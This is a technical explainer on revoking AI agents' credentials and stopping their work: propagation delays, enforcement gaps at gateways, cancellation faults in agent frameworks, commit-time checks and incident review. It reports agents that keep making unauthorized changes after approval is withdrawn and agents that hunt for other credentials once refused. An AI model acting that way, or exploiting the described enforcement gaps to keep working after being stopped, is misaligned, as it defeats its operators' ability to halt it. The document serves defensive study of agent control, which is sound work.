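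The estimate has limits. The July 11 rate is an average over many agents and a full day, so it hides busier periods, and the July 10 average was only about 0.8 actions a minute. The July 11 rate also includes commands that didn't use a stolen credential and leaves out any actions that Hugging Face couldn't recover. The formula counts all actions equally, but one action was enough to delete the database at PocketOS, while many of the 7,677 at Hugging Face may have done little harm on their own.

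The time to spread is often the shortest of the three, but it can become the longest once a company automates its alerts and decisions. A service that keeps accepting a signed access token for an hour after its revocation would allow about 320 more actions, even if the company flagged the token and revoked it immediately.

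## How a revocation reaches the systems that must enforce it

Suppose an operator disables the support agent at 10:05. The identity system records this in its database almost immediately, but the agent's tools are behind eight gateways, and each gateway accepts or rejects requests independently. The agent can keep using the tools behind any gateway that hasn't yet received the change.

### Caches, push and poll

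Much of the delay comes from caches, or stored answers. A gateway that reuses each answer for five minutes may also be querying a regional copy of the identity database that runs up to three minutes behind the original. These delays add up. If a credential is revoked at 10:05, the gateway could query the regional copy just before 10:08, get the old answer, and rely on it until almost 10:13. A gateway that checks only the signature and expiry time of a self-contained token never queries the database, so it accepts the token until it expires.

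The identity system can shorten the wait by notifying other systems of the revocation. With push delivery, it sends a message as soon as something changes. With poll delivery, the receiver requests new messages at regular intervals. Push is usually faster, but if no messages arrive, either nothing has changed or the connection has failed, and the receiver can't detect which. A receiver that polls will detect a failed connection, but it may receive a revocation up to a full interval late.

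### Shared Signals and CAEP

The identity system and the gateways may belong to different companies, so they need a common format for revocation messages. The OpenID Foundation approved one, the Shared Signals Framework, in September 2025. Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*, describes it as the result of more than six years of work by tens of companies. Under the framework, a transmitter sends signed messages about security events to a receiver. The two sides first agree on which types of event and which accounts the messages will cover, and on whether the transmitter will push messages or the receiver will poll for them.

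A companion standard defines the events themselves. In *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (2025), Cappalli and Tulshibagwale describe an event called session-revoked, which announces that a particular session has ended. A slightly simplified message about the support agent might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "order-gateway",
  "jti": "event-5512",
  "iat": 1796119510,
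  "sub_id": { "format": "opaque", "id": "support-agent-session-81" },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": { "event_timestamp": 1796119500 }
  }
}
```

The last field gives the time of the revocation, 10:05, and "iat" gives the time the transmitter created the message, ten seconds later. An investigator can subtract the first from the second to see how long the transmitter took. In one of the standard's examples, the difference is 168 seconds.

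The "sub_id" field identifies the sessions the receiver should end. It can identify a single session, or a combination such as a user and a device, and then the event applies to every matching session. If the company identifies only the support agent's own session, a receiver may not connect the event with the tokens of the agent's helpers.

A transmitter sends another event, credential-change, when someone creates, changes, revokes or deletes a credential. The standard's list of credential types includes passwords and certificates but not API keys. A transmitter and receiver can agree to add other types, so a company that wants to announce revoked API keys has to arrange this with each partner.

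Microsoft built its continuous access evaluation on this standard. The version for user accounts is older and broader than the one for service principals, and it matters when an agent uses access that a person has delegated to it. According to Microsoft, when an administrator revokes a user's refresh tokens, Entra ID sends an event to services such as Exchange Online. On the next request, the service checks the token and any events about that user. It then refuses the token and returns a challenge that sends the application back to Entra ID, which prompts the user to sign in again.

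The broader version still leaves large gaps. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), from the blog of the security company ERNW, describes a test in which researchers requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft's own services and looked for the mark that shows support for continuous access evaluation. Of the 740 tokens they could read, only 33 had the mark. It was missing from the tokens for Key Vault and Azure Storage, the services that attackers emptied in several of the intrusions described above.

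As with service principals, the feature covers only applications that request it, so someone who steals a refresh token can avoid it unless the company has tied that token to a device.

### Accepting a request and completing it

Sometimes the party that discovers the problem doesn't run the authorization server. For example, a company's security tool may detect that someone has taken over the support manager's account, but an outside service issued the tokens for that account. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request for this case. The tool sends the service's authorization server a single identifier, such as the manager's email address. The server must then revoke all her refresh tokens and make her sign in again before it issues new ones.

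This would also end the support agent's delegated access to her account at that service, but it can't end only the agent's access. Parecki treats the request as a possible means of attack, because anyone able to send it could log out every user. The draft therefore recommends giving the security tool a credential that allows revocation requests and nothing else.

If the server accepts the request, it returns code 204, which means only that revocation has begun, so some of the manager's tokens may still work. The server should also invalidate her access tokens, but it may report success without doing so, since this can be impractical for self-contained tokens. If the user is unknown, the server returns code 404, so a mistyped address produces an error, whereas a mistyped token under RFC 7009 produces a success response.

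A security team may need to know when the server has revoked all the tokens, for instance before it lets the manager back into her account. The draft allows the server to confirm this by sending a session-revoked event back to the tool, but doesn't require it. Companies can't count on finding any of these features, because Parecki's draft expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing at the IETF, which publishes many internet standards.

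### Six stages of a revocation

Even a completion notice from the authorization server describes the issuer's side, while the support agent's calls go through the gateways. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the whole path into six stages:

- **C0, recorded:** the issuer has written the revocation in its own records.
- **C1, queued:** the transmitter has stored a signed message for delivery.
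- **C2, acknowledged:** the receiver has confirmed that the message arrived.
- **C3, stored:** the receiver has checked the message and saved it permanently.
- **C4, enforced:** every gateway has saved an instruction to refuse the credential and has returned a receipt.
- **C5, no effect observed:** during a set period after the revocation, no call through any of the gateways has had a lasting result.

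They count a revocation as complete under this condition:

complete(*e*, *W*) = C0(*e*) and, for every gateway *g* in *G*(*e*), C4(*g*, *e*) and C5(*g*, *e*, *W*)

Here *e* is the revoked delegation, *G*(*e*) is the set of gateways that might accept it, and *W* is the observation period. C1 to C3 are useful signs of progress but aren't part of the condition.

Both C4 and C5 are necessary. A gateway might return a receipt and then fail to apply the revocation. And if the support agent happens to make no calls for ten minutes, there will be no effects even at a gateway that never received the revocation. To establish C5, someone has to examine the files and database records directly, because a faulty gateway's log may be wrong.

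Liu and colleagues also prove that evidence ending at C3 can't establish completion. The proof compares two cases. In both, the issuer records the same revocation, sends the same message, and gets the same acknowledgment from a receiver that has saved the message. In the first case, every gateway then gets the instruction and refuses the agent. In the second, the connection between the receiver and one gateway fails, and a call through that gateway deletes a case note. An operator who sees only C0 to C3 sees the same evidence in both cases, so she must reach the same conclusion. If she declares the revocation complete, she is wrong in the second case, but if she doesn't, she can never confirm a revocation that worked. She could avoid this only with evidence from the gateways or a further guarantee, such as a gateway refusing all calls whenever it loses contact with its receiver.

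The researchers built a monitor that applies the condition. It reports a revocation as complete, partly enforced, uncertain or violated, and a late receipt doesn't erase a violation. They checked it against eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that treated C3 as completion wrongly accepted all seven of the others, a rule based on C4 accepted five, and the monitor accepted none. Because the researchers wrote the cases, these figures illustrate the kinds of error but don't show how common they are.

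The monitor's verdict is also limited to the gateways on its list and the chosen period. If the company has left a ninth gateway off the list, the monitor can report completion while the agent continues to use that gateway.

### Testing a revocation that stops halfway

To measure what happens between C3 and C4, Liu and colleagues set up 16 servers in Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, pushed session-revoked events to two receivers, and each receiver forwarded them to its own four gateways. The gateways sat in front of a file service and a database. The researchers prepared 225 calls, each meant to write one file or one database row, and assigned 113 to the first receiver's gateways and 112 to the second's.

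The experiment had 30 blocks, each with three phases. In the normal phase, the researchers revoked the agent's session, let the messages through, and sent all 225 calls. In the fault phase, a firewall rule cut the second receiver off from its four gateways but left all other connections working. In the recovery phase, the researchers removed the rule, waited for the missing receipts, and sent the calls again.

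| Phase | Second receiver | Gateways that refused calls | Calls that took effect in each block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Acknowledged and stored the event | 8 | 0 of 225 |
| Fault | Acknowledged and stored the event | 4 | 112 of 225 (49.78%) |
| Recovery | Still had the event | 8 | 0 of 225 |

The counts were the same in all 30 blocks and in a repeat of the experiment on a new set of 16 servers. In each run, 3,360 calls took effect after the revocation, although Keycloak had recorded every event as delivered.

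The 49.78% follows from the design of the experiment, because the researchers caused the fault and had assigned 112 calls to the gateways it cut off. If they had cut off only one gateway, about 28 calls would have taken effect. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how often receivers lose contact with gateways in practice, but it confirms that an issuer can see the same thing whether a revocation has worked or half failed.

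In a smaller test, one receiver got the event by push and the other had to poll for it. Until the second receiver polled, its gateway still allowed calls; afterward, both gateways refused all 225 calls. But polling would not have repaired the fault in the main experiment, because Keycloak stops treating an event as pending once a receiver acknowledges it. A company that wants automatic repair therefore has to trigger it when a gateway's receipt is missing, rather than when a delivery fails.

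### What a live agent did

The main experiment used a fixed list of calls, but a real agent reacts to the results it gets. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested the standard agent from MCPMark, a set of tasks for agents that use tools. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini and tried ten tasks involving files or databases, each twice per condition. The researchers revoked its session after its first tool call had finished but before it got the result.

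With full enforcement, the agent made 31 further calls in 17 of 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With partial enforcement, the receivers stored the event, but all of the agent's further calls still got through. It made 344 of these calls in 18 of 20 runs, and they had 145 effects, 66 on files and 79 on databases.

The two totals don't measure relative risk, because the refusals changed what the agent did next. After a refusal, it made about two calls per run and then stopped, whereas an agent that met no refusal made about 19. An operator therefore can't rely on a revoked agent to finish soon on its own, because it has no reason to stop while its calls still succeed.

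GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, and it completed only 4 of the 60 tasks. A current model would probably use any remaining access more effectively. It might also respond to a refusal by looking for another credential, as the agents did in the Hugging Face incident, so the 31 calls may underestimate how persistent a newer agent would be.

Two of the researchers' other predictions failed. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, they combined push delivery with backup routes that let a gateway get the revocation from its peers or from a shared log. They had set a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway in advance, but the method needed 9.5 when half of the direct messages failed. Even then, each gateway accepted an average of only 1.7 calls after the revocation. When 20% of the direct messages failed, the average was 0.9, compared with 50.5 when the gateways only polled a log. The researchers had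 also expected a schedule based on risk to reduce harm by at least 30% compared with a uniform one, but it did slightly worse on records of real agent tasks.

### How long cloud providers take

A large cloud provider has many more than eight enforcement points, and its customers can't see most of them. But customers can measure how long a revocation takes by deleting a key and continuing to use it until every request fails. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* describes such a test by the security company Aikido. ERNW's researchers ran a similar test on Microsoft user accounts, and Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives the provider's own estimates of how long permission changes take to reach its systems.

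| Change | Time until it takes full effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes | Measured by Leon |
| Deleting a newer type of Gemini key | About 1 minute | Measured by Leon |
| Deleting a Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Measured by Leon |
| Revoking a user's access to SharePoint or Teams | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds | Measured by Insinuator |
| Revoking a user's access to Exchange Online | Often up to 5 minutes | Measured by Insinuator |
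| Removing a role in a Google Cloud policy | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or more | Stated by Google Cloud |
| Removing an account from a Google Cloud group | Typically several minutes, possibly hours | Stated by Google Cloud |

The figure for Google API keys comes from ten trials, in which deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes. The Hugging Face agents, at their average rate on their busiest day, would take about 85 actions in that time. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, probably because the requests reached different servers. A thief whose request fails may therefore succeed by trying again.

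Google tells customers in its console that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests". Leon reports that customers cannot speed up the deletion or confirm that it has finished. He also reports that Google closed Aikido's report as "won't fix" because the company considers the delay a known property of the system. Aikido sells security products and has an interest in the publicity, but anyone with a Google account could repeat the test. Aikido advises customers to assume that a key works for 30 minutes after deletion and to watch for requests that use it.

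Google deletes service account keys much faster, which suggests that the size of its network isn't the main obstacle. But even a few seconds can matter. Leon cites an earlier finding that a deleted AWS key kept working for about four seconds, long enough for a thief's program to create a new credential with it. A company that checks for added credentials should therefore repeat the check after the delay.

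How access is removed also affects how quickly the change takes effect. According to Google Cloud, removing an account from a group generally takes longer to spread than adding one. An operator who needs to stop an agent quickly should therefore edit the policy that grants it access, or add one that denies access, and update the groups later. Similarly, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency*, enabling an encryption key version takes effect instantly, but a disabled version typically remains usable for up to a minute, and in exceptional cases for several hours.

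According to Microsoft's documentation, delays can last up to 15 minutes. The measured times were shorter, but Insinuator warns that they rest on only three measurements for each combination of service and event. Restrictions on the networks from which a user may connect took effect instantly every time. The services already have a copy of these rules and can apply them to each request without waiting for a message.

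Microsoft also lets some of the tokens covered by continuous access evaluation last up to 28 hours instead of about an hour, reasoning that events will end them early if needed. The longer lifetime is reasonable only if the right event occurs and reaches the service. A thief who copies a 28-hour token unnoticed has much longer to use it. Administrators can restore the shorter lifetime by setting a rule on how often users must sign in.

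### When a credential's status is unknown

A gateway will eventually be unable to check whether a credential is still valid. It can then refuse the request (failing closed) or allow it (failing open).

Failing closed can turn a small fault into a large outage. Google Cloud's Service Control component checks authorization, policies and usage limits for every API request, according to the network monitoring company ThousandEyes. On June 12, 2025, a policy change triggered an error in its new code for checking usage limits. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that this code lacked appropriate error handling. Service Control crashed repeatedly, and requests to Google Cloud and Google Workspace failed even though nothing was wrong with the customers' credentials.

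In its report on the outage, which the booking software company Ventrata reproduced for its customers, Google promised to redesign Service Control to fail open, so that it could still serve requests if one of its checks failed. That is sensible for usage limits, where the worst result is that some customers temporarily use more than they should. If a check for revoked credentials failed open, a thief could get back in during the next outage.

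A system can also fail open without anyone choosing it. In December 2023, AWS had a fault that delayed changes to accounts, credentials and roles, while existing ones kept working normally, according to the notice reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023). A company that tried to revoke a stolen credential during the fault might have found that it still worked.

Liu and colleagues simulated both policies. When 20% of status checks failed, failing closed blocked 20% of legitimate requests. Both policies also required 600 messages per gateway, compared with about 8 for push delivery with backup routes, because the gateway checked status on every request. The researchers don't recommend either policy for all cases.

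If the gateways fail open, a thief who can block the status checks can keep using a revoked credential. If they fail closed, someone who can crash the status service can stop all of the company's agents without stealing a credential.

A company can choose separately for each tool what the gateway does when it can't get a current answer from the identity system. The gateway for parcel lookups could rely on the last known answer for up to 15 minutes and then refuse requests. A revoked helper might get some extra lookups, but a short fault in the identity system wouldn't interrupt customer service. For refunds, deletions and bulk exports, the gateway should refuse immediately. This will sometimes delay a legitimate refund, but the company can issue it an hour later, whereas it may never recover an exported customer list.

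## Work that continues after a credential is revoked

Suppose the support agent asks the email service at 10:04 to send 300 customers a refund notice at 10:30, and all eight gateways refuse the agent's requests by 10:07. The email service checked the API key when it accepted the 10:04 request. Unless it checks the key again at 10:30, it will send the notices.

Agents can leave unfinished work in many places. A queue stores messages until a program is ready to process them, and a scheduled job runs at a set time. A callback is a request that one service sends to another when something happens, such as a payment clearing. A reservation sets aside money or stock for a later step. A provider may also have started a long operation, such as a bulk deletion, that it will finish without checking the credential again. Watching the gateways for effects, the last of the six stages described earlier,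 can miss all of this work, because seeing no effects for ten minutes doesn't rule out a job scheduled for midnight.

### Requests that passed the check earlier

Even a very short delay between checking a permission and acting on it can be long enough for work to continue after the permission is revoked. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, tested this on widely used systems by holding a request just after the system approved it. Santos-Grueiro then withdrew the permission or cleared the pending work, waited for the system to show that this had succeeded, and released the request.

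| System | What was still in progress | Effects after the reported success | After a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kafka, which stores streams of messages | An approved write, when every server had already removed the sender's permission | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers | An approved request to save settings | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| NATS, which passes messages between programs | A message that a program was already handling, when NATS showed none stored or pending | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

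The test deliberately held the requests, so these figures show that late effects are possible but not how often they happen. The Kafka result also contradicted Santos-Grueiro's first model, which treated a revocation as complete once every server had applied it.

The Kubernetes repair checks the permission again just before saving. The Kafka repair blocks new requests and waits for earlier ones to finish before it reports success, so an earlier write may still go through, but the operator no longer gets a success message while it is pending.

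### What a cancellation, a process exit and a revocation prove

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang describe a shutdown in which every step succeeds but the work continues. An agent has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with a provider. The operator cancels the agent's task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees that the agent's process has ended. But the message is still in the queue, and a worker, a program on another machine, picks it up and puts the reservation into effect.

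At the support company, the reservation might be a $400 refund at a payment provider, and the message might tell the worker to pay it. The customer would receive the money after the operator had concluded that the agent had stopped. Zhu and Wang compare what the operator's three pieces of evidence establish:

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation notice | The service running the task accepted the cancellation or tried to carry it out | Whether the underlying work, its subtasks or messages already passed on can still have effects |
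| Process exit | One process ended | Whether it left tasks, credentials, scheduled jobs or queued messages elsewhere |
| Token revocation | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Derived credentials, stored answers, work already accepted, and effects that don't require the token |

Cancellation is the easiest of these to misread because, under both MCP and A2A (a protocol for passing tasks between agents), it only asks the other side to try to stop the work. Stopping would be hard to guarantee, since remote work may already be past the point where anyone can stop it.

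### Stop commands that leave work running

A stop command can fail even inside the software that runs the agent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks for building agents: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Most of the tests used small programs with no AI model, so their results reflect the frameworks rather than a model's choices.

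In all six frameworks, a tool could produce an effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Khan calls this a cancellation orphan. In the Python frameworks, the outcome depended on how the tool ran. Tools written to hand control back to the framework at intervals stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. Tools running on a separate thread finished their work because the framework could not interrupt the thread. An operator who presses "stop" probably doesn't know which kind of tool is running.

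Timeouts had a similar fault. In three frameworks, work took effect after the program had reported a timeout, which Khan calls a timeout zombie. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work had finished. OpenAI's framework will not set its own time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, which is less convenient but avoids a false report.

Pausing for human approval was also unreliable. Five of the frameworks can pause before an action, but in all five, the pause stopped only one branch of the work, and an action on a parallel branch went ahead. Khan then ran four AI models in LangGraph on tasks chosen to trigger this fault. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the action took place while the run was waiting for a decision. The rate ranged from 0 of 300 runs with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o.

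These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the models usually made changes one at a time on ordinary benchmark tasks, and newer models may behave differently. The fault itself depends on the framework. In these runs, the action went ahead every time a model requested the two steps together.

More frequent checks help prevent an agent from continuing to work after it has been told to stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which describes the software that carries out a model's tool calls, compares checking once per step with checking before every tool starts. If the software checks only once per step, a tool can start after the operator has pressed "stop". Checking before each tool prevents this, though one of the stop tests still failed once in ten grouped runs for an unknown reason.

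Khan's fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve every effect. It holds requests during a pause and rejects them after a cancellation. It blocked the unapproved action in all 1,200 runs and added about a millisecond to each write. However, it can block only requests that pass through it, and it can't recall one it has already released. For example, if the email service accepted 300 notices at 10:04, only that service can stop them at 10:30.

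### Checking authority at the moment of commitment

A service commits an effect when it makes the effect permanent. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that the service check the agent's authority as part of the commit, so that the authority can't change between the check and the commit. In a database, the check and the write would belong to one transaction, which either succeeds as a whole or changes nothing.

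The check covers more than whether the credential is valid:

- The permission must still be in force and cover this exact effect.
- The facts on which someone based the approval must still hold.
- Any earlier steps that the effect depends on must be complete.
- The request must match the approved one, including its target and contents.
- Nobody may have cancelled the branch of work that produced the request.

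All of this evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and she approves the change again but then withdraws the second approval. A service that checks each item separately could combine the first approval, which nobody withdrew, with the current version number from the second, and make a change that no valid approval covers.

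Software makers have already had to fix faults of this kind. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the product did something that the approval didn't cover. In the other five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script. In one, a queued action still ran after the operator had tightened the policy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories involved one product, OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is across the industry.

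To test the proposed check, Santos-Grueiro had agents fix software bugs and publish the results. In one set of runs, the release service withdrew permission to publish to the live system after the agent had read the approval. Without the check, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 12 attempts to publish to the live system after the withdrawal, and all succeeded. None succeeded in the 12 runs with the check. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent then published to a separate test system for which it still had permission, as its instructions allowed.

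The code passed its tests even when the agents had no right to publish it. A company that measures only whether an agent completed its task would therefore count these runs as successes.

Another experiment used simulated business services to test whether a company could stop an agent by telling it that its authority had ended. Partway through each task, someone withdrew an approval or changed a fact the approval depended on. The table shows how often the agent still completed the task by making an unauthorized change when the service had no check to block it.

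| Model | Agent not told | Agent told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safety filters refused some of the runs. Telling the agent about the revocation helps and takes little effort, but it can't replace the check, because a revocation may come after the agent has last looked. Twelve of Qwen's 15 unauthorized completions happened because Qwen had sent the final request before the notice could arrive. A manipulated agent might also ignore the notice.

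The check is harder when one company holds the approval and another makes the change, because they can't share a database transaction. Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation that allows one exact change, works once and soon expires. The reservation can remain valid after a revocation until it expires, so it creates a small amount of pending work itself. A shorter lifetime reduces that risk but makes legitimate work fail. In one desktop test with 16 busy workers, about 99% of changes to separate records succeeded when reservations lasted one second, and almost none succeeded when they lasted a tenth of a second.

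The added cost was small. Approving a request took between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds longer on average than with a simpler authorization program.

An agent's tools may not offer the necessary check even if the underlying service does. GitHub's own interface can block a merge if the code has changed since its review, but Santos-Grueiro found that GitHub's MCP tool lacked this option. The same study checked whether a safety-relevant control was preserved in 20 operations on various services. Developers' software libraries kept the control in all 20, but the agent tools kept it unchanged in only 11.

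### Withdrawing access after each subtask

An agent with less access can leave less work running after its credential is revoked. Santos-Grueiro (2026) applies this idea to coding agents in *Lingering Authority*, since they often keep access for a whole task when they need it for only one part. A program called Portico gives the agent a temporary handle for a particular file and type of action, then withdraws it when a trusted event occurs, such as the relevant tests passing. The agent may remember the file's name, but it can't use the file without a new grant. Saying that it has finished or still needs access doesn't affect the handle.

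In ten runs, the agent tried to read a file again after the subtask had ended. Portico refused all of these reads, as well as six scripted attempts to write through an old handle. A version of Portico that never withdrew handles allowed all of the reads and writes.

This protection made some tasks harder to finish. On one set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with Portico, compared with 180 of 185 with a fixed list of permitted tools and files. Some agents failed because their access was too narrow or they had no way to request more. Most of these runs used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model.

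Portico processed requests one at a time in these tests. If a handle ends while an action is in progress, the action can still go through unless the system checks the handle again just before the action takes effect.

### Accounting for every pending item

A company that uses several providers has to combine their evidence, and separate reports can mislead it. Suppose the order system reports that its outgoing queue is empty, then sends a message to the warehouse. The warehouse reports that its incoming queue is empty just before the message arrives. Both reports were true when they were made, but the message can still cause a shipment.

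Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for this problem. At the support company, it would work as follows:

1. **Retire the authority at a recorded moment.** At 10:05, the company moves the support agent's authority from version 7 to version 8 in a permanent record. The issuer stops creating or extending credentials under version 7. The record also lists the messages already sent under that version and the services that must respond.
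2. **Place a barrier where effects are committed.** Each service starts refusing version 7 at the step that makes an effect permanent. If the payment provider installs its barrier at 10:07, it refuses a refund attempted at 10:08, even if the message requesting it entered the queue at 10:00. A refund that it accepted at 10:06 stands, but the provider must issue a receipt showing that it came before the barrier.
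3. **Account for every item in transit.** Each message has a unique identifier and must have exactly one recorded outcome: the destination accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired under a limit that the provider enforces. Accepted messages need further checks, because they may have started new work.
4. **Combine the evidence into a verdict.** A separate program checks that all the reports concern the same shutdown and that no listed service is missing.

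The third step compares identifiers, because matching totals could hide a mistake. If one message disappears and another is recorded twice, the number sent still equals the number received. The protocol requires three lists to match exactly:

messages sent = messages listed at the shutdown = messages with a final outcome

Work that another party has independently authorized can continue, but the system first has to switch it to that party's current authority, not just relabel it, and record the change.

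The protocol then returns one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Every listed service has a barrier, and every relevant item has an acceptable outcome | Rely on the result for those services |
| Not stopped | There is evidence of a particular task, message or effect that remains a problem | Deal with that item |
| Cannot tell | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | Get the evidence or isolate the service |

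One confirmed piece of leftover work is enough to conclude "not stopped", even if other evidence is missing. Waiting doesn't change "cannot tell" to "stopped", though an operator who has heard nothing for an hour may be tempted to close the incident.

### Testing the protocol

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 cases. In the central comparison, a worker scheduled an effect before anyone tried to stop it, confirmed the cancellation, and then attempted the effect anyway.

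| What the test did | Result of the late attempt |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task only | Accepted in 2 of 2 cases |
| Retired the authority but placed no barrier | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
| Retired the authority and placed a barrier | Refused in 2 of 2 |
| Did both, then restarted the system or used a process with outdated information | Refused in 2 of 2 |

The comparison suggests that the barrier is what stops work already on its way. Retiring the authority is still necessary because the agent could otherwise keep issuing new credentials.

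All 17 cases had the expected outcome, and a separately written checker confirmed each one. The researchers then altered records of the tests in 44 ways, for example by making a message appear to have been sent after the shutdown. The checker rejected all 44 altered versions, even though the researchers had recalculated the checksums each time so that it couldn't detect the change from a mismatch alone.

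These results come from a test suite. The researchers chose the cases and the expected outcomes, the effects were harmless records on a local system, and the tests contacted no outside provider. The results show that the program follows its rules in those cases, but not that an email service or a payment company would supply the evidence the protocol needs.

### Committed effects and providers that can't confirm

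None of these methods undoes an effect that a service has already committed. If the payment provider accepted the $400 refund at 10:06, the protocol can record it and still return "stopped", because the retired authority can't cause another refund. Recovering the money is a separate task that needs its own authorization.

Like the gateway monitor's verdict, this one covers only the services on the company's list. It also assumes that their reports are accurate.

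Some providers offer no way to list pending work, block it or confirm that it has ended. Zhu and Wang show that no outside protocol can make up for this, because two such providers could return the same answers while only one still had a job waiting. The only sound verdict for either provider is therefore "cannot tell".

The company may still be able to block the job's effect in a later system. For example, if a delivery firm later tries to change an order, the order database can refuse the request. The company controls no later system that could block the 300 refund notices. Before it lets an agent schedule emails, the company should therefore find out whether the email service can list and cancel scheduled emails.

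## Reviewing tool calls, data access and changes

Suppose the email service lets the company cancel the 300 refund notices before 10:30. Whether the company should cancel them depends on who asked the agent to send them, and revoking the agent's credentials doesn't show that. The company has to find out what the agent did that morning, with which credentials, and on whose instructions.

### Opening the review automatically

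Many systems record a revocation as an event that can trigger a review. When an administrator deletes an employee's tokens on GitHub, for example, the audit log records entries such as "personal_access_token.destroy" and "oauth_access.destroy", according to GitHub. A monitoring rule can open a case for each entry and fill in the credential's owner, the time and the reason for the revocation.

Most of these cases will be routine, because employees leave and keys reach the end of their planned life. Someone can close a routine case in a minute. Without the rule, whoever revoked a credential in an emergency has to remember to ask for a review once the emergency seems to be over.

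A company can also lose evidence by delaying the review. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes an interface that lets a company request the prompts, responses and tool calls of its Copilot agents, but only for the past 48 hours. If someone revokes a token on Friday evening and the review starts on Monday, the company will have lost access to the relevant records unless it was already streaming them to its own storage.

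A flag should trigger a review even if the credential has expired, because the agent may already have used it to copy or change data.

### Which period to review

The review should start at the earliest date the compromise could have begun, which may be months before the alert. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert on July 19, 2026, six days after the last recorded action in the attack on Hugging Face, so a review that started at the alert would have missed the whole attack. OpenAI later found that agents had first written a file to its Artifactory server on April 20 and had first used the server to reach outside hosts on May 26.

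The right starting point depends on what went wrong:

- **Theft:** the moment an outsider could first have copied the credential, such as the day a developer published it. If nobody knows, the review starts on the day the issuer created it.
- **A planted instruction:** the moment the text arrived somewhere the agent could read it.
- **Unprompted misuse:** the day the agent got the permission it misused. A recent change of model or instructions is a good place to look first, but the agent may have misused the permission before that.

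The period under review ends when the last possible effect has occurred, not when someone orders the revocation. So in the example, the review has to cover the notices scheduled for 10:30.

An investigator can begin with the records from the hour around the flag, where she is most likely to find something urgent, and work backward. But the company shouldn't close the case until she has reached the start of the period under review.

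### Whether to revoke, save evidence or watch first

Responders disagree about what to do in the first few minutes. Some favor revoking credentials immediately because the agent may still be doing harm, some of it permanent. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises organizations to stop ongoing harm first. If an agent seems to be misusing its tools, it says to disable the tools and revoke the tokens, then use the logs to work out the extent of the incident. Microsoft uses the same order in its example of a stolen token. This order makes the most sense when the agent can still delete data, send messages or pay money. At PocketOS, taking even a minute to save evidence first would have left too little time to stop the harm.

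Others would save evidence first. According to Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm*, the most common mistake in these incidents is to fix the problem before preserving the evidence, because restarting or updating the agent destroys much of it. It is hard to know how common the mistake is, but losing evidence can hinder an investigation. The credentials that connected OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's, for example, were in files that OpenAI had preserved.

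Saving evidence before revoking an agent's credentials is reasonable if the agent can do no further harm in the meantime. When OpenAI took Artifactory offline on July 5, it also preserved the server's storage. The agents could no longer use the server, so revoking their credentials was less urgent.

A responder can revoke an agent's credentials without losing its memory, because deleting a key at the email service, for example, doesn't affect that memory. AI Investigations, an unofficial playbook from June 2026, summarizes its advice as "cut the hands, not the brain". The responder revokes the credentials at the services that accept them, then suspends the agent's process without ending it. On Linux, the command "kill -STOP" freezes a program and leaves its memory intact.

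The responder should do both at nearly the same time, because an agent that is still running may look for another credential if one is refused.

The third option is to leave the credential working for a short time and watch what the intruder does. An intruder who holds five credentials and loses one knows that the company has noticed, and may quickly use the other four. Watching might reveal all five, letting the company revoke them together. GitHub recommends a safer form of this, in which administrators check which credentials can access the enterprise before acting, then choose the narrowest response that will work. This only requires looking at a list, so the company doesn't have to wait for the intruder's next move.

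Leaving an agent running to watch it is much riskier than doing the same with a person because the agent works so fast. At the average rate of the Hugging Face agents on their busiest day, an agent could take about 160 more actions in 30 minutes. Watching is defensible only if the agent can't make lasting changes or reach valuable data, and if someone with the authority to stop the agent watches the whole time and has agreed on when to stop watching. Switching the agent to read-only tools prevents it from making changes, but it could still copy a customer list.

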